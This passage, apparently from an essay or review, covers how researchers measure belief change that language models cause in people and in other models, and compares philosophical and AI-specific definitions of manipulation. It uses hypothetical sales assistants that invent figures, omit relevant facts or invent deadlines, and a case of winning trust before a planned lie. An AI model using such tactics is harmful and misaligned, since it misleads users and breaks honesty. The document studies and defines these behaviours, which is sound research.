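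Refinement can shift credences too. Pettigrew's *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?* gives the example of a person who divides her credence equally between a friend being liberal, centrist or conservative. She then learns that liberals divide into ordoliberals and classical liberals, and reasonably spreads her credence equally over the four possibilities, which raises her credence that the friend is liberal from a third to a half. An assistant could use the same effect to sell heating systems. If a buyer starts with a credence of a third in each of A, B and C, and the assistant divides C into three models, spreading credence equally over the five options raises the total for C to 0.60. The assistant has given no argument for C, and on Pettigrew's view the buyer need not have been irrational.

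Pettigrew concludes that rationality constrains responses to awareness growth much less than responses to evidence, because becoming aware of a new possibility can make people stop trusting their earlier credences. In a similar model by Schipper (2025), an agent is unsure which prior to hold and may switch priors after becoming aware of a new event. If people can stop trusting their earlier credences in this way, a large divergence from them is not a sign that anything went wrong.

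The usual fix is to add a catch-all answer, "something else", to the first questionnaire. Steele and Stefánsson doubt that people can make sense of a credence in possibilities they cannot describe. Many philosophers also see no principled way to set that credence. In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, de Canson argues that this is not a reason to abandon catch-alls. She regards all awareness growth as refinement, so on her view learning about D would split an answer the homeowner already had.

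An experimenter can add the box without settling this dispute, but the result depends heavily on what people put in it. Suppose D ends at 0.50 and the other systems keep their ratios.

| Old credence in "something else" | KL of posterior from prior | Total variation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.61 | 0.49 |
| 0.05 | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.30 |

Total variation is the safer choice here, as it is for other small credences. Listing D by name in the first questionnaire would give a more reliable estimate of the starting credence, but participants would then encounter D before the assistant could introduce it.

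*Awareness revision and belief extension* (Roussos 2024) splits awareness growth into two steps, first revising the set of possibilities and then extending belief to them. Evaluators could likewise report two things separately: which answers an assistant added, and how much credence each one received. They can report the first without a prior for an added answer such as D.

### A change of question

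An assistant can also influence which question the user asks, which is called agenda-setting. The homeowner wants to know which system is cheapest, and the assistant replies that the real issue is which one an installer can fit before winter. She starts comparing installation dates and buys B. Her credences about cost may not have changed, and she may have had no settled view about installation dates, so there may be no change of credence to measure.

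Warstadt and Agha describe a proposal that would measure part of this by scoring a new question by its mutual information with the old one. The score is how much the person should expect the answer to the new question to change their beliefs about the old one, measured as KL divergence. In the consumer test of C from the first section, the homeowner gave a good result a probability of 0.15. A good result would change her heating credences by 0.395 nats, and any other result would change them by 0.017 nats. The question "Did C do well in the test?" therefore scores 0.15 × 0.395 + 0.85 × 0.017, or 0.074 nats. A question about the colour of the casing would score zero, so a low score can help identify a distraction.

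Nelson found some support for this way of valuing questions. Students ranked four questions by how well they would tell two kinds of imaginary creature apart, and 32% of them gave exactly the order that mutual information predicts. None gave the order predicted by diagnosticity, a rival measure based on how many times likelier an answer is under one hypothesis than under another. Diagnosticity becomes infinite if any possible answer would rule a hypothesis out, however rare that answer is. Among about 500 people Nelson observed on a university campus, "Does this person have a beard?" had infinite diagnosticity for identifying someone's sex, but asking it led to a correct guess only 59% of the time, compared with 93% for asking about hair length.

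Mutual information measures only how much the answer to the new question would reduce uncertainty about the old one. If the assistant turns the homeowner's attention from cost to a possible gas leak, the score may be close to zero, even though the change of subject could save her life. Whether a new question is a distraction or an improvement depends on what she has reason to care about, which her credences don't determine.

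### Answers on a scale

When the answers are prices, the evaluator has to choose the brackets. Suppose they are £10,000 wide. An assistant that raises a firm estimate from £9,900 to £10,100 moves all of the homeowner's credence into a new bracket, while one that raises it from £10,100 to £19,900 moves none. Narrower brackets would detect the second change, but total variation would then give both changes the maximum score.

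In *Representing Relevance*, Hartzell (2025) measures the relevance of a remark by adding the KL divergences in both directions. For a continuous quantity, such as how far a cannonball will fly, Hartzell replaces the sum over possible answers with an integral, so the answers don't have to be grouped into brackets. The result still doesn't depend on how far apart the answers are.

The Wasserstein distance solves that problem, giving £200 for the first change and £9,800 for the second. But someone must decide how far apart two estimates are. If the homeowner can borrow at most £12,000, a rise in her estimate from £11,500 to £12,500 matters more than one from £6,000 to £7,000, yet the distance in pounds is the same for both.

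### Choosing what to measure

The obvious response to these problems is to measure belief change on many questions, which can separate some of the four assistants from the first section. On "Must I decide tonight?", the pressing assistant, which invented a deadline, would score highly and the complete assistant would score zero. But an assistant that truthfully reported a deadline would also score highly.

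The scores also don't add up to a meaningful total. Because the three questions overlap, the divergences for "A or not?", "B or not?" and "C or not?" sum to 0.600, while the change on the full question was 0.395. Unrelated questions avoid the overlap but accumulate noise, since a divergence is never negative and random errors can't cancel out. If someone answers 100 unrelated questions at 50%, and later answers each at 45% or 55% for no reason, the divergences sum to 0.50 nats, which is more than the assistant's whole effect on the heating question.

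Weighting questions by their bearing on the user's decision would keep trivial changes from outweighing important ones. Hartzell suggests a threshold for relevance that falls as the stakes rise. A shift of 0.01 in the chance of bad weather is irrelevant to a birthday party but relevant to climbing Everest. Hartzell leaves open how to calculate the stakes. This would be hard for a chatbot because its developer rarely knows what users will do with an answer.

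People also care about beliefs that have no bearing on their next decision. Nelson re-examined an experiment in which participants rated medical tests as useful even when the results could not improve the chance of a correct diagnosis. The original researchers called this a bias, but it largely disappears if the tests are scored by how much they change beliefs. A measure that weights beliefs only by their effect on decisions would miss influence on beliefs like these. It would also need a rule for cases where the assistant changes the user's priorities, and therefore the weights. If the assistant has convinced the homeowner that speed matters more than cost, a shift in her beliefs about cost counts for much less under her new priorities than under her old ones. Using the old priorities is safer, because otherwise an assistant could lower its score by persuading users to care less about the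 beliefs it changed.

The last option is to let the user choose the question. This respects her purposes, and the developer doesn't have to guess them. But the score depends on whether she happens to ask about B alone or about all three systems. She also can't choose a question about a system she has never heard of, or think to ask whether the chat will change her trust in a consumer group.

A workable compromise is to fix the questions before the conversation. The user would first answer her own question, with its main answers listed separately and a box for "something else". She would then answer a few standard questions about whom she trusts and what she plans to do. Evaluators should report these results separately, along with any new answers or questions the assistant introduced.

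## Measuring belief change in language models and in people

A divergence compares two sets of credences, so researchers first have to obtain both. This is fairly easy when the reader is a language model, because the model gives a probability to every possible next word and researchers can run it on the same question with and without a message. People can only report their credences, often inaccurately, and researchers can't return a person to the same starting state to ask the question again.

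### The persuasion score

Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, measured how much a short statement, which they call a context, changes a model's answer to a question. For example, they might tell the model that the capital of Slovenia is Oz before asking it to name the capital. A context's persuasion score is the KL divergence of the model's answer probabilities with the context from its answer probabilities without it.

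A model's susceptibility on a question is the average persuasion score over many contexts. Du and colleagues define it as the mutual information between context and answer, so it measures how much the answer depends on which context the model sees. Each persuasion score compares the model's answer in one context with its average answer across all the contexts, not with its answer to the bare question. Suppose half the contexts raise the model's credence in "yes" to 0.9 and half lower it to 0.1. The average credence is 0.5 and each context scores 0.368 nats, so the susceptibility is also 0.368. If every context raised the credence to 0.9, the average would be 0.9 too and the susceptibility would be zero, even if the model gave "yes" only 0.5 with no context.

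The researchers tested six Pythia models, which are open research models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on 122 kinds of fact, such as capitals and official languages. Each kind had 100 subjects, half real and half invented, and 600 contexts. Contexts that mentioned the subject of the question scored significantly higher than irrelevant ones for at least 95% of open queries and 83% of closed (yes-or-no) queries. The 6.9-billion-parameter model was significantly less susceptible about real subjects than about invented ones for 73 of the 122 kinds of open query, as one would expect if it had learned something about the real ones.

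Du and colleagues then checked whether the score tracks success in changing the model's answer. They had the same model answer each question after each context, and compared contexts whose answer it adopted with contexts after which it kept its original answer. The contexts whose answer it adopted had significantly higher scores for 59% of open queries, but for only 34% of closed ones. The researchers suspect that single words strongly influence yes-or-no answers, for example that "not" in the context makes "No" more likely.

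The result for closed queries may also be weak because KL measures how far a credence moves, whether or not the answer changes. A context that moves a model's credence in "yes" from 0.49 to 0.51 reverses its answer but scores 0.0008, while one that moves it from 0.60 to 0.95 scores 0.333 without changing the answer. The weak result therefore shows that "persuasion score" is a misleading name for a measure that also counts reinforcement, but not that the score is wrong.

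The scores are also approximate. Du and colleagues looked only at the first token (a word or piece of a word) of the answer, because estimating the probabilities of whole answers takes much more computing. The method therefore can't distinguish between answers that begin with the same token.

### Adding a direction

KL divergence shows that a context changed the answer probabilities but not which answer gained. Nguyen, Du and colleagues (2025), in *How Persuasive is Your Context?*, make this complaint about the earlier score and propose a targeted persuasion score. The researcher picks a target, usually one answer with a probability of 1, and calculates

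score = W(answers without the context, target) − W(answers with the context, target),

where W is the Wasserstein distance. The score is positive if the context brought the model closer to the target and negative if it pushed the model away. In the simplest version, all wrong answers are equally far from the target, and the score is just the change in the target's probability. Applied to the homeowner, it would be 0.40 with system C as the target, −0.10 with B and −0.30 with A.

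Other versions account for how close the answers are to one another. Suppose a model has to rate a film from 0 to 9, and the target is 9. Without a review, it gives 3 a probability of 0.8 and 5 a probability of 0.2. After a favourable review, it gives 5 and 7 a probability of 0.5 each. If the distance from 0 to 9 counts as 1, the average distance from the target falls from 0.62 to 0.33, so the score is 0.29. The simplest version would give a score of zero, because the model still gives 9 a probability of zero.

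Nguyen and colleagues used film ratings to look for effects that don't show in a model's top answer. They gave models nine positive reviews and one negative review of the same film and varied the position of the negative one. The negative review had more influence at the start or end than in the middle. This pattern appeared in the targeted score but not in the ratings the models gave.

In another test, a model placed sentences from British party manifestos on a five-point scale from left to right, with experts' ratings as the target. Five examples labelled by experts moved the model 0.062 towards the experts on social issues, but 0.072 away from them on economic ones. KL would have been positive in both cases, so it would not have shown the difference in direction. A detailed definition of left and right moved the model by only 0.011 on social issues, but the standard deviation across sentences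 was about 0.31, because large movements in opposite directions mostly cancelled out in the average. An average of signed scores can hide such movements, so it should be reported with a measure of spread.

The method also needs a finite list of answers. Nguyen and colleagues suggest grouping free-form replies by meaning, which brings back the problem of how to divide up the question.

### A distribution over wordings

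Roy's master's thesis, *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* (2025), uses Jensen-Shannon divergence to score arguments between language models. One model, playing an assigned character, argues for or against a propagandistic tweet about the war in Ukraine. Another plays a skeptic and states its belief before and after reading the argument. The divergence compares probability distributions, so its meaning depends on what those probabilities refer to.

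The skeptic answers five differently worded questions about the same tweet. In two, it rates on a five-point scale how convinced it is that the tweet is true or, separately, that it is false. In two more, it answers yes or no to the same claims, and in the last it chooses between "true" and "false". Roy turns each response into a score from 0 to 1, scales the five scores so that they sum to 1, and compares the result before and after. The "distribution" is therefore over five wordings about one statement, rather than over the possible answers to one question or ratings of many statements.

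Unlike credences in the answers to a question, the five scores need not sum to 1, and rescaling them so that they do can erase a real change. If an argument doubled the skeptic's agreement with every wording, the rescaled scores would stay the same and the divergence would be zero.

The result also depends on how the "false" wordings are coded. In Roy's worked example, a high score on these wordings means disbelief. A perfectly consistent skeptic whose credence rose from 0.2 to 0.8 would then have a divergence of 0.187, close to the 0.193 that ordinary Jensen-Shannon divergence gives for "true or false?". But if a researcher reversed those scores so that a higher number always meant more belief, a change that would be harmless in most questionnaires, the same skeptic would have five equal scores both times and the divergence would be zero.

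Roy adapted the method from BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models. The BIG-bench version gave the divergence a plus or minus sign to show whether belief rose or fell, and Roy dropped the sign to measure only the size of the change. Asking five questions makes sense because small models often answer inconsistently. Averaging the five answers into one credence, after reversing the answers to the "false" wordings, would keep that benefit and avoid the scaling problem.

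### Several signals from one model

Researchers can't be sure what a model believes even when they have direct access to its probabilities. They can measure its confidence by the probability of the answer text, the confidence the model states in words, or the probability it gives to "true" when asked whether its own answer is true. *Not One Belief* (2026) compares these measures in the same conversations and describes them as dissociated, so a divergence calculated from one might not match a divergence calculated from another.

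Researchers can question a model without affecting the rest of the conversation, an advantage over studies of people, who remember being asked. *BayesBench* (2026) reveals facts about a social dispute one at a time and tracks the probability a model assigns to someone having been in the wrong. In conversations with a simulated user, the researchers add a multiple-choice question after each turn, read the model's probability for each answer, and leave the question out of the rest of the conversation.

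### Asking people for credences

Experimenters usually ask people to answer on a slider from 0 to 100. An answer to "How likely is it that this statement is true?" is a credence, but an answer to "How much do you agree?" may be an attitude, like the policy ratings in the AISI experiments.

*The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) describes the midpoint of its agreement scale as "neutral / uncertain", so the same rating could come from someone who has weighed a policy and finds it evenly balanced or from someone who has never heard of it. If someone rates their agreement with a policy at 60, an experimenter can put 0.6 and 0.4 into the KL formula, but the result can't be interpreted in the usual way, as an expected gain in log score, because no fact will show which number was right.

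The measures from earlier sections keep their meaning when they are applied to true credences. *Confirmation bias* (2025) had people answer questions before and after talking to a chatbot, and measured the change in the log odds they gave to the chatbot's guess. On average, people moved towards the guess even when it was wrong, though less than when it was correct. The log odds rose by 0.80 for wrong guesses and 1.51 for correct ones, which multiplies the odds by about 2.2 and 4.5.

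A question with more than two possible answers needs several sliders that sum to 100 or some other way to enter a whole distribution. Leemann, Stoetzer and Traunmüller compared five such methods in online surveys and say that reliable results are difficult to get.

### Paying for honest credences

A slider gives people no particular reason to be careful, so economists often pay participants under a rule that makes honest reporting the best strategy. They call this incentive-compatible elicitation. One such rule, the binarized scoring rule, turns a version of the Brier score into a chance of winning a fixed prize. *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2022) tested it with a prize of $8 and a hidden urn that was either red or blue. A participant who reports a credence of q in red wins with probability 1 − (1 − q)² if the urn is red and 1 −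 q² if it is blue. The last column gives the overall chance of winning for someone whose real credence in red is 0.8.

| Reported credence in red | Chance of winning if red | Chance if blue | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| 0.9 | 99% | 19% | 83% |
| 0.8 | 96% | 36% | **84%** |
| 0.7 | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 0.6 | 84% | 64% | 80% |

Earlier rules paid different amounts, which encouraged cautious people to report credences closer to the middle. A fixed prize avoids this in theory, because anyone who wants the best chance of winning should report honestly. *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) points out that the method still assumes the prize is worth the same to a participant whichever answer is true.

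In practice, understanding the payments made people's reports less accurate. Danz and colleagues told participants the true probability of a red urn, so they knew the honest answer. Participants who also saw their chances of winning misreported more often than those who didn't, and their errors tended towards 0.5. This may be because, as the table shows, reporting 0.7 instead of 0.8 lowers the overall chance of winning by only one percentage point and raises the chance of winning if the less likely urn is drawn. *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* reanalysed the data and confirmed the bias.

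This bias can greatly reduce the measured KL divergence. Suppose a message raises a person's credence from 0.80 to 0.99, but she reports 0.89 afterwards. The real divergence is 0.181 nats, but the one calculated from her report is 0.029.

Danz and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which paid reports were more accurate than unpaid ones. The case for payment looks weaker online, where most AI persuasion experiments take place. In *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online*, Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon compared two incentive-compatible methods with simple unpaid reports and found that the paid methods required more mental effort. *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, a summary of the study, reports that the paid methods did not improve average accuracy and that the binarized rule produced systematically larger errors.

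Payment can also distort the behaviour that a credence is about. *Nondistortionary belief elicitation* (2025) describes a participant who must answer a question and then state how likely his answer is to be right. If he is unsure of the right answer, he may earn more by choosing an obviously wrong one and reporting that it is almost certainly wrong. Policy opinions have no correct answer to pay for. A plain slider with a clearly worded question is therefore a reasonable default for online work, provided that the analysis allows for error.

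### How noise becomes influence

Suppose a person's belief doesn't change, but each of her two reports of it has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The variances of the errors add, so the difference between the reports has a standard deviation of √(10² + 10²), or about 14 points. If the errors follow a bell curve, the average size of the difference is about 11 points.

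Averaged over many people, these errors cancel out in signed changes but not in divergences. On a yes-or-no question, this person would show an average total variation of 0.11 and an average squared distance of 0.04 after reading a message that had no effect on her. Recruiting more participants would reduce the uncertainty in these averages but would not correct the error.

If errors are unrelated to the real change, the average squared change is the real part plus a part due to noise, which an experimenter can estimate from people who received no message and subtract. The same correction fails for total variation. If a message really moved everyone by 40 points, the average measured absolute change would still be about 40, because almost nobody's errors would be large enough to reverse the direction. Subtracting the 11 points seen without a message would leave only 29.

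KL is even harder to correct because the effect of an error depends on the credence. Averaging answers to several questions about the same belief reduces the noise before any divergence is calculated, as long as the errors are not all in the same direction.

### What a control group can correct

Noise can also look like persuasion in a particular direction. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) asked participants to rate a claim from 0 to 100, then had an AI argue for the claim if the rating was 50 or below and against it otherwise. Suppose real opinions average 50 with a standard deviation of 20, and each report adds random error with a standard deviation of 10. Among people who first report 80, more will have overstated their opinion than understated it. Their second reports would therefore average 74 even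 if the AI made no argument, and the 6-point drop would look like persuasion.

A control group shows the same effect, so subtracting the group's average change removes that effect. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in their opinions, attentiveness and reporting errors. The control group also corrects for news that breaks during the study.

What the control group does determines which effect an experiment measures. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), quiz takers earned money for accuracy while an AI or a human tried to steer them towards right or wrong answers. A control group of 180 took the quiz alone, so the comparison includes any effect of simply having a conversation. The neutral chats in the experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues would remove that effect. In both designs, people who heard an argument may still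 report more agreement than they feel because they think the researchers want it, which would bias the result.

Even with a control group, a trial can't measure how much a message changed any one person. Suppose that in a large trial, half of the treatment group and half of the control group end with a credence of 0.3, and the rest end with 0.7. The message may have affected nobody. Or it may have moved everyone who would have ended at 0.3 to 0.7, and everyone who would have ended at 0.7 to 0.3. The average individual influence would be 0 in the first case and 40 points in the second, but the data would look the same. Measuring people's credences beforehand makes the second case less plausible if few of them move, but it can't rule out that a person who stayed at 0.7 would otherwise have drifted to 0.3.

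This limits what researchers can learn about divergences from an experiment. A randomised trial identifies the average signed effect because the average of the differences equals the difference of the averages. The average divergence, however, depends on how each person's credence with the message pairs with their credence without it. Researchers can compute the divergence between the two groups' average credences, but for KL this is never greater than the average divergence within individuals. In the example above, the divergence between the group averages would be zero even if the message had changed everyone's credence.

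### Detail and confidence in an AI's answers

Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, tested which features of an AI's answer change people's beliefs. Their 304 American participants each judged 12 factual claims and 12 opinions, before and after reading an AI's response. Detailed responses had at least two sources, two facts and two statistics, while brief ones had one source, one fact and at most one statistic. The researchers also rewrote the responses in a hedged, neutral or highly confident tone without changing their content. Every participant saw all six combinations of detail and tone.

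Participants used a slider from 0 to 100 that they could not leave at 50, so they had to take a side. The researchers defined a belief switch as a change of side, and belief shift as the number of points moved towards the AI's position. Someone who moves from 55 to 45 after the AI disagrees has switched with a shift of 10, while someone who moves from 95 to 55 has a shift of 40 but has not switched. On a factual claim, belief shift is the simplest targeted persuasion score on a 100-point scale, with the AI's position as the target.

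The average shift was 10.6 points for hedged responses, 15.6 for neutral ones and 13.2 for highly confident ones. More detail raised the shift by an estimated 3.7 points. Detail and a neutral tone also made switching sides more likely, but a highly confident tone had no significant effect on switching compared with a hedged one. A study that counted only switches would therefore have missed the effect of high confidence.

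The researchers also sorted responses by the kind of change. Participants misread which side the AI was on about 10% of the time, so the table gives the share of each kind both by the AI's actual position and by the position participants thought it had.

| Change | By actual position | By perceived position |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's side | 21.0% | 23.6% |
| Already agreed and became surer | 28.7% | 32.6% |
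| Disagreed and became less sure | 9.0% | 9.6% |
| No change | 22.1% | 22.1% |
| Moved away from the AI's position | 19.3% | 12.2% |

Reinforcement was the most common result, and a count of changed minds would omit it. Misreading accounts for much of the movement away from the AI. Some of the rest may be reporting error, although showing participants their earlier answer on the slider probably reduced that error.

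The study had no control group that answered twice without seeing an AI response, so the total shift of 10 to 16 points may include changes that would have happened anyway. The differences between tones and levels of detail are still causal, because the researchers varied both at random. Participants also shifted more on factual claims than on opinions (15.4 points versus 10.9), but that comparison is less secure because the AI was always right about the facts and the slider measured probability in one task and agreement in the other.

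### Tracing beliefs turn by turn

Two ratings of a belief can't show when in a conversation it changed, so Moore and colleagues asked participants to rate the claim again after every message from the AI. In most cases the AI was GPT-5 and the conversation lasted four turns. They analysed 255 conversations, each with a different person. In the main comparison, 32 people discussed standard debate topics, 106 discussed a decision of their own, such as whether to leave a job, and 24 talked to the AI aloud. All three groups moved significantly further towards the AI's side than the control group, which discussed an unrelated topic. But the control group had only nine people, and the researchers recruited some groups at different times, so this is weaker evidence than a large randomised trial would provide.

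The turn-by-turn ratings fell into two patterns. One group of 44 people ended only about 4 points closer to the AI's side. The other 40 ended about 44 points closer, after a large early jump and a partial retreat. The average for all 84 is about 23 points, which describes neither group well. Moore and colleagues used a grouping method that always returns as many groups as the researcher requests, and they acknowledge that the total amount of movement largely drove the split. The early jump and partial retreat are more informative than the split, because a single rating at the end would show only the change that remained.

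More ratings also add more noise, so adding up signed changes is safer than adding up absolute ones. A four-turn conversation has six ratings, including one before and one after, and therefore five changes. With an error of 10 points in each rating, the absolute changes would add up to about 56 points for someone whose opinion never moved.

Moore and colleagues warn that people who are questioned repeatedly may settle on a number and stick to it. Asking people directly how much a conversation changed their minds has its own bias, because they may answer a different question, such as how they feel about the topic. The researchers recommend asking what people would have thought without the conversation, which reduces this bias but still relies on their guess.

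Many studies avoid these problems by using language models as stand-ins for people. Moore and colleagues tested such stand-ins with a crude persuader that only repeated that the claim was true or false. An ordinary model playing a person changed its belief more in response to this repetition than to GPT-5's arguments. In one case, repetition raised its belief from 0.03 to 0.92, while GPT-5 hardly changed it. The crude persuader ranked second of six by its effect on this stand-in, but last by its effect on a stand-in that kept an explicit set of linked beliefs and updated them by rules. The skeptics in Roy's experiments were ordinary models playing assigned characters, so a high score there is weak evidence that the same argument would persuade a person.

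## What separates manipulation from persuasion

The four heating assistants change the homeowner's credences in exactly the same way, so something other than that change must make some of them manipulative. Philosophers have proposed several accounts of what it is, most of which assume a human manipulator with aims. To apply them here, we can assume that a heating company designed each assistant and knew how it would behave.

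### Influence that bypasses reason

Manipulation can work through a person's reasoning as well as around it. Subliminal advertising would be the clearest case of going around it if it worked as people imagine, since a message too brief to notice would make someone want a drink without giving her anything to think about. Many people count only this kind of influence as manipulation and call the rest persuasion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised by Robert Noggle in 2026) points out that this definition leaves out most everyday manipulation, because people subjected to guilt trips, flattery or nagging still deliberate. *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (Gorin, 2014) adds the example of a presidential candidate who doubts that God exists but quotes Scripture to win religious voters. The tactic works only because the voters can reason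 from his apparent faith to the conclusion that he is like them. The definition also leaves out the fabricating and selective assistants, because the homeowner draws sensible conclusions from what they tell her.

A looser version treats any non-rational influence as manipulation. That covers the pressing assistant, whose warnings have no bearing on heating costs. But it also covers things few people would call manipulative, such as graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking, or dressing up for a job interview, which gives the interviewer little evidence of what the candidate is usually like.

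In more recent versions, manipulation makes a person's reasoning work worse. One of Gorin's cases shows the appeal of this view. A doctor wants a very ill patient of ninety to decline a treatment, so he tells her, truthfully, that 10% of patients do not survive it. He knows she would have insisted on the treatment if he had said that 90% do. He adds no false belief but exploits a bias she already has. Massimo Renzo's account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, would cover the doctor. Renzo thinks a manipulator intentionally interferes with someone's efforts to respond to her reasons, so that she fails to do what she has reason to do or does it for the wrong reason. But "reasons" can mean the ones she recognises, the ones that really exist, or the moral ones, and whether an act counts as manipulation may depend on which is meant.

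### Trickery and pressure

*Manipulative Actions* (Noggle, 1996) defines manipulation as the attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that govern them. Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the relevant ones. Desires should match what the person believes she has most reason to do, and emotions should fit the facts. For example, Iago in Shakespeare's *Othello* uses insinuation and a misplaced handkerchief to convince Othello that his wife is unfaithful.

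This account fits the heating assistants well. The fabricating assistant plants false beliefs, and the pressing assistant causes anxiety that the facts don't justify. The selective assistant violates the ideal of relevance, because Noggle counts deliberately omitting relevant information as a violation. One of his examples is a charity that doesn't tell donors how much of their money goes to salaries and other overheads.

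Noggle admits that there is no procedure for deciding what is relevant, and even the complete assistant has to leave something out. Philosophers also disagree about whose standard of relevance applies. Noggle originally held that it is the manipulator's own, so a company that sincerely thought servicing costs were trivial would not be manipulating anyone by omitting them. If the standard is objective, the omission could be manipulation even if the company was sincere.

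The main counterexamples are tactics such as nagging and emotional blackmail. A teenager who nags for a new phone hides nothing, and the parent who gives in may not believe anything false. Noggle tried to explain similar cases as misplaced attention. In one example, Hansel sulks so that Gretel will give too much weight to his taste for Chinese food when it is her turn to choose. In a 2025 book, Noggle treats giving in to pressure as a different kind of mistake, acting against one's own better judgment. But a tired parent may correctly judge that a peaceful evening is worth the price of a phone, and so buying it would not go against their better judgment.

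Other philosophers treat pressure as a distinct form of manipulation, somewhere between persuasion, which exerts none, and coercion, which leaves no reasonable alternative. In an example from Faden, Beauchamp and King, a doctor makes it clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient is not convinced but takes it to stay on good terms with him. Iago manipulates Othello without penalizing him for disbelief, so most defenders of this view claim only that pressure is one way to manipulate. Defining manipulation as "trickery or pressure" covers more cases, but it doesn't explain why the two belong together. The pressing assistant uses both, nagging with repeated warnings and lying about the deadline.

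### Hidden influence

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, argue that concealment distinguishes manipulation from other kinds of influence. They define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. An influence is covert if the person is unaware of it and could not easily discover it by trying to work out what was affecting them. Rational persuasion and coercion are open, since the target usually knows what is going on.

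Their examples come mainly from online advertising. In 2017 an Australian newspaper reported on internal documents about Facebook's alleged ability to detect when teenagers felt insecure or worthless. Facebook said it had never used this to target adverts. An advertiser who targeted teenagers this way would be exploiting their vulnerable feelings without their knowing that those feelings had anything to do with the advert.

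On this account, whether the selective assistant manipulates the homeowner depends on what she thinks it is. If she thinks it is a neutral adviser, its choice of facts is a hidden influence. If it introduces itself as the sales assistant for system C, she can allow for its bias.

Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, objects that some manipulation is open. In one of his cases, borrowed from Gorin, a worker openly encourages a rival for promotion, who is a recovering alcoholic, to start drinking again. In another, an expert in online marketing sees more and more adverts for baby products as she approaches 30. She knows exactly why they appear, yet she begins to doubt her decision not to have children. Susser and colleagues suspect that most such cases are failed attempts at concealment, and argue that people can take an influence into account once they know about it. That reply is weak in the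 marketing expert's case, because her knowledge didn't protect her.

Klenk also objects that the account makes manipulation depend on how alert the victim is. If the homeowner had noticed what the company was doing, then on this account it would not have manipulated her, even though its conduct was the same. He worries that this would encourage governments to teach the public to spot tricks when they should be restraining the people who use them.

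### Good reasons and careless influence

Gorin argues that someone can manipulate another person using only good reasons and sound arguments. He starts from the philosopher Claudia Mills's observation that manipulators treat reasons as "causal levers" and care only whether they work. Mills concludes that manipulators pass off bad reasons as good ones. Gorin replies that manipulators who care only about what works will use a good reason whenever it works best.

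In his main example, a man plans to tell a woman an enormous lie in two months. Until then, he wins her trust with sensible advice, sound arguments and claims she can easily check. He then has to leave the country and never tells the lie. She has reasoned well throughout and has good grounds for trusting him. Yet if she later read his journal, she could reasonably conclude that he had been manipulating her for two months.

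A heating company could spend a year winning customers' trust with an assistant that gives complete information, then switch to one that fabricates it. Every transcript from that year would look like honest advice. A critic could reply that only the plan was manipulative, but even then, a reviewer couldn't find the plan in any one conversation.

Klenk's own account puts the fault in the manipulator's attitude to reasons. A person acts manipulatively if he

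- aims to get someone to do, think or feel something by a particular method, and
- disregards whether that method reveals to her any reasons she may have for it.

The man who plans the lie fits this description, because he would have used any other method that won her trust equally well. Klenk, in *Rethinking Manipulation*, later replaced "careless" with "indifferent", since many manipulators plan with great care. *Interpersonal Manipulation* uses the same idea against trickery accounts, arguing that manipulators choose whatever works, and that if this makes someone violate a norm, the violation is a side effect and not their aim.

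Klenk's definition of manipulation is very broad. By this definition, parents who distract a small child are manipulating the child, and officials who set a helpful default option are manipulating the public, because they care about people's interests but not about showing them the reasons. Coercion may also count as manipulation. Klenk accepts these results and holds that manipulation is often permissible. That is consistent, but people who call a chatbot manipulative usually mean it as a criticism, and under Klenk's definition they would need a further argument to show that anything is wrong.

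| Account | Complete | Fabricating | Selective | Pressing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason, strictly understood | No | No | No | Doubtful |
| Trickery | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pressure | No | No | No | Yes |
| Hidden influence | No | Yes | Yes, unless she knows it is selling C | The false deadline is hidden but the urging is not |
| Carelessness | Only if the company would have used anything that sold C | Yes | Only if the company chose the facts just because they sell | Yes |

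### Definitions for AI systems

A heating company has aims, but it is much less clear that a language model does. Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, therefore wrote a definition that doesn't require intent. A system's communication is manipulative if a person responds to it in a way that benefits the system, and does so for at least one of these reasons:

- the communication bypassed her rational deliberation;
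- she adopted a faulty mental state;
- she was under pressure, because the system would impose a cost on her for not doing what it said.

Kenton and colleagues look for the benefit in the system's objective function, the quantity that its training increases. This condition is meant to separate systematic manipulation from error. If the fabricating assistant's training rewarded it for selling system C, invented figures that led to a sale would be manipulative. If its training rewarded only accuracy, the same figures would be a mistake, however badly they misled the homeowner.

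Kenton and colleagues concede that the definition may be too broad, since jokes and stories can also create false beliefs or play on emotions, but they prefer to know about all such behaviour, even when it benefits the user. The definition may also be too narrow in one respect. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) note in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that a model can learn manipulative tactics by imitating human writing, and the objective alone doesn't explain the origin of tactics learned this way.

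Carroll and colleagues describe four features that a definition of manipulation might include, each of them hard to measure, but don't settle on a single definition.

**Incentives.** A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so increases its reward in training. Researchers can look for this incentive by drawing a causal diagram and checking for a path from the system's action to its reward that runs through the person's beliefs or behaviour. An assistant rewarded for each sale has such a path, because its message can change the homeowner's belief in C, which can lead her to buy and so increase the reward. An assistant graded for accuracy by an independent engineer has no such path, as long as the homeowner's beliefs don't affect the grade. But a system may not learn behaviour that its training would reward, so an incentive doesn't prove manipulation.

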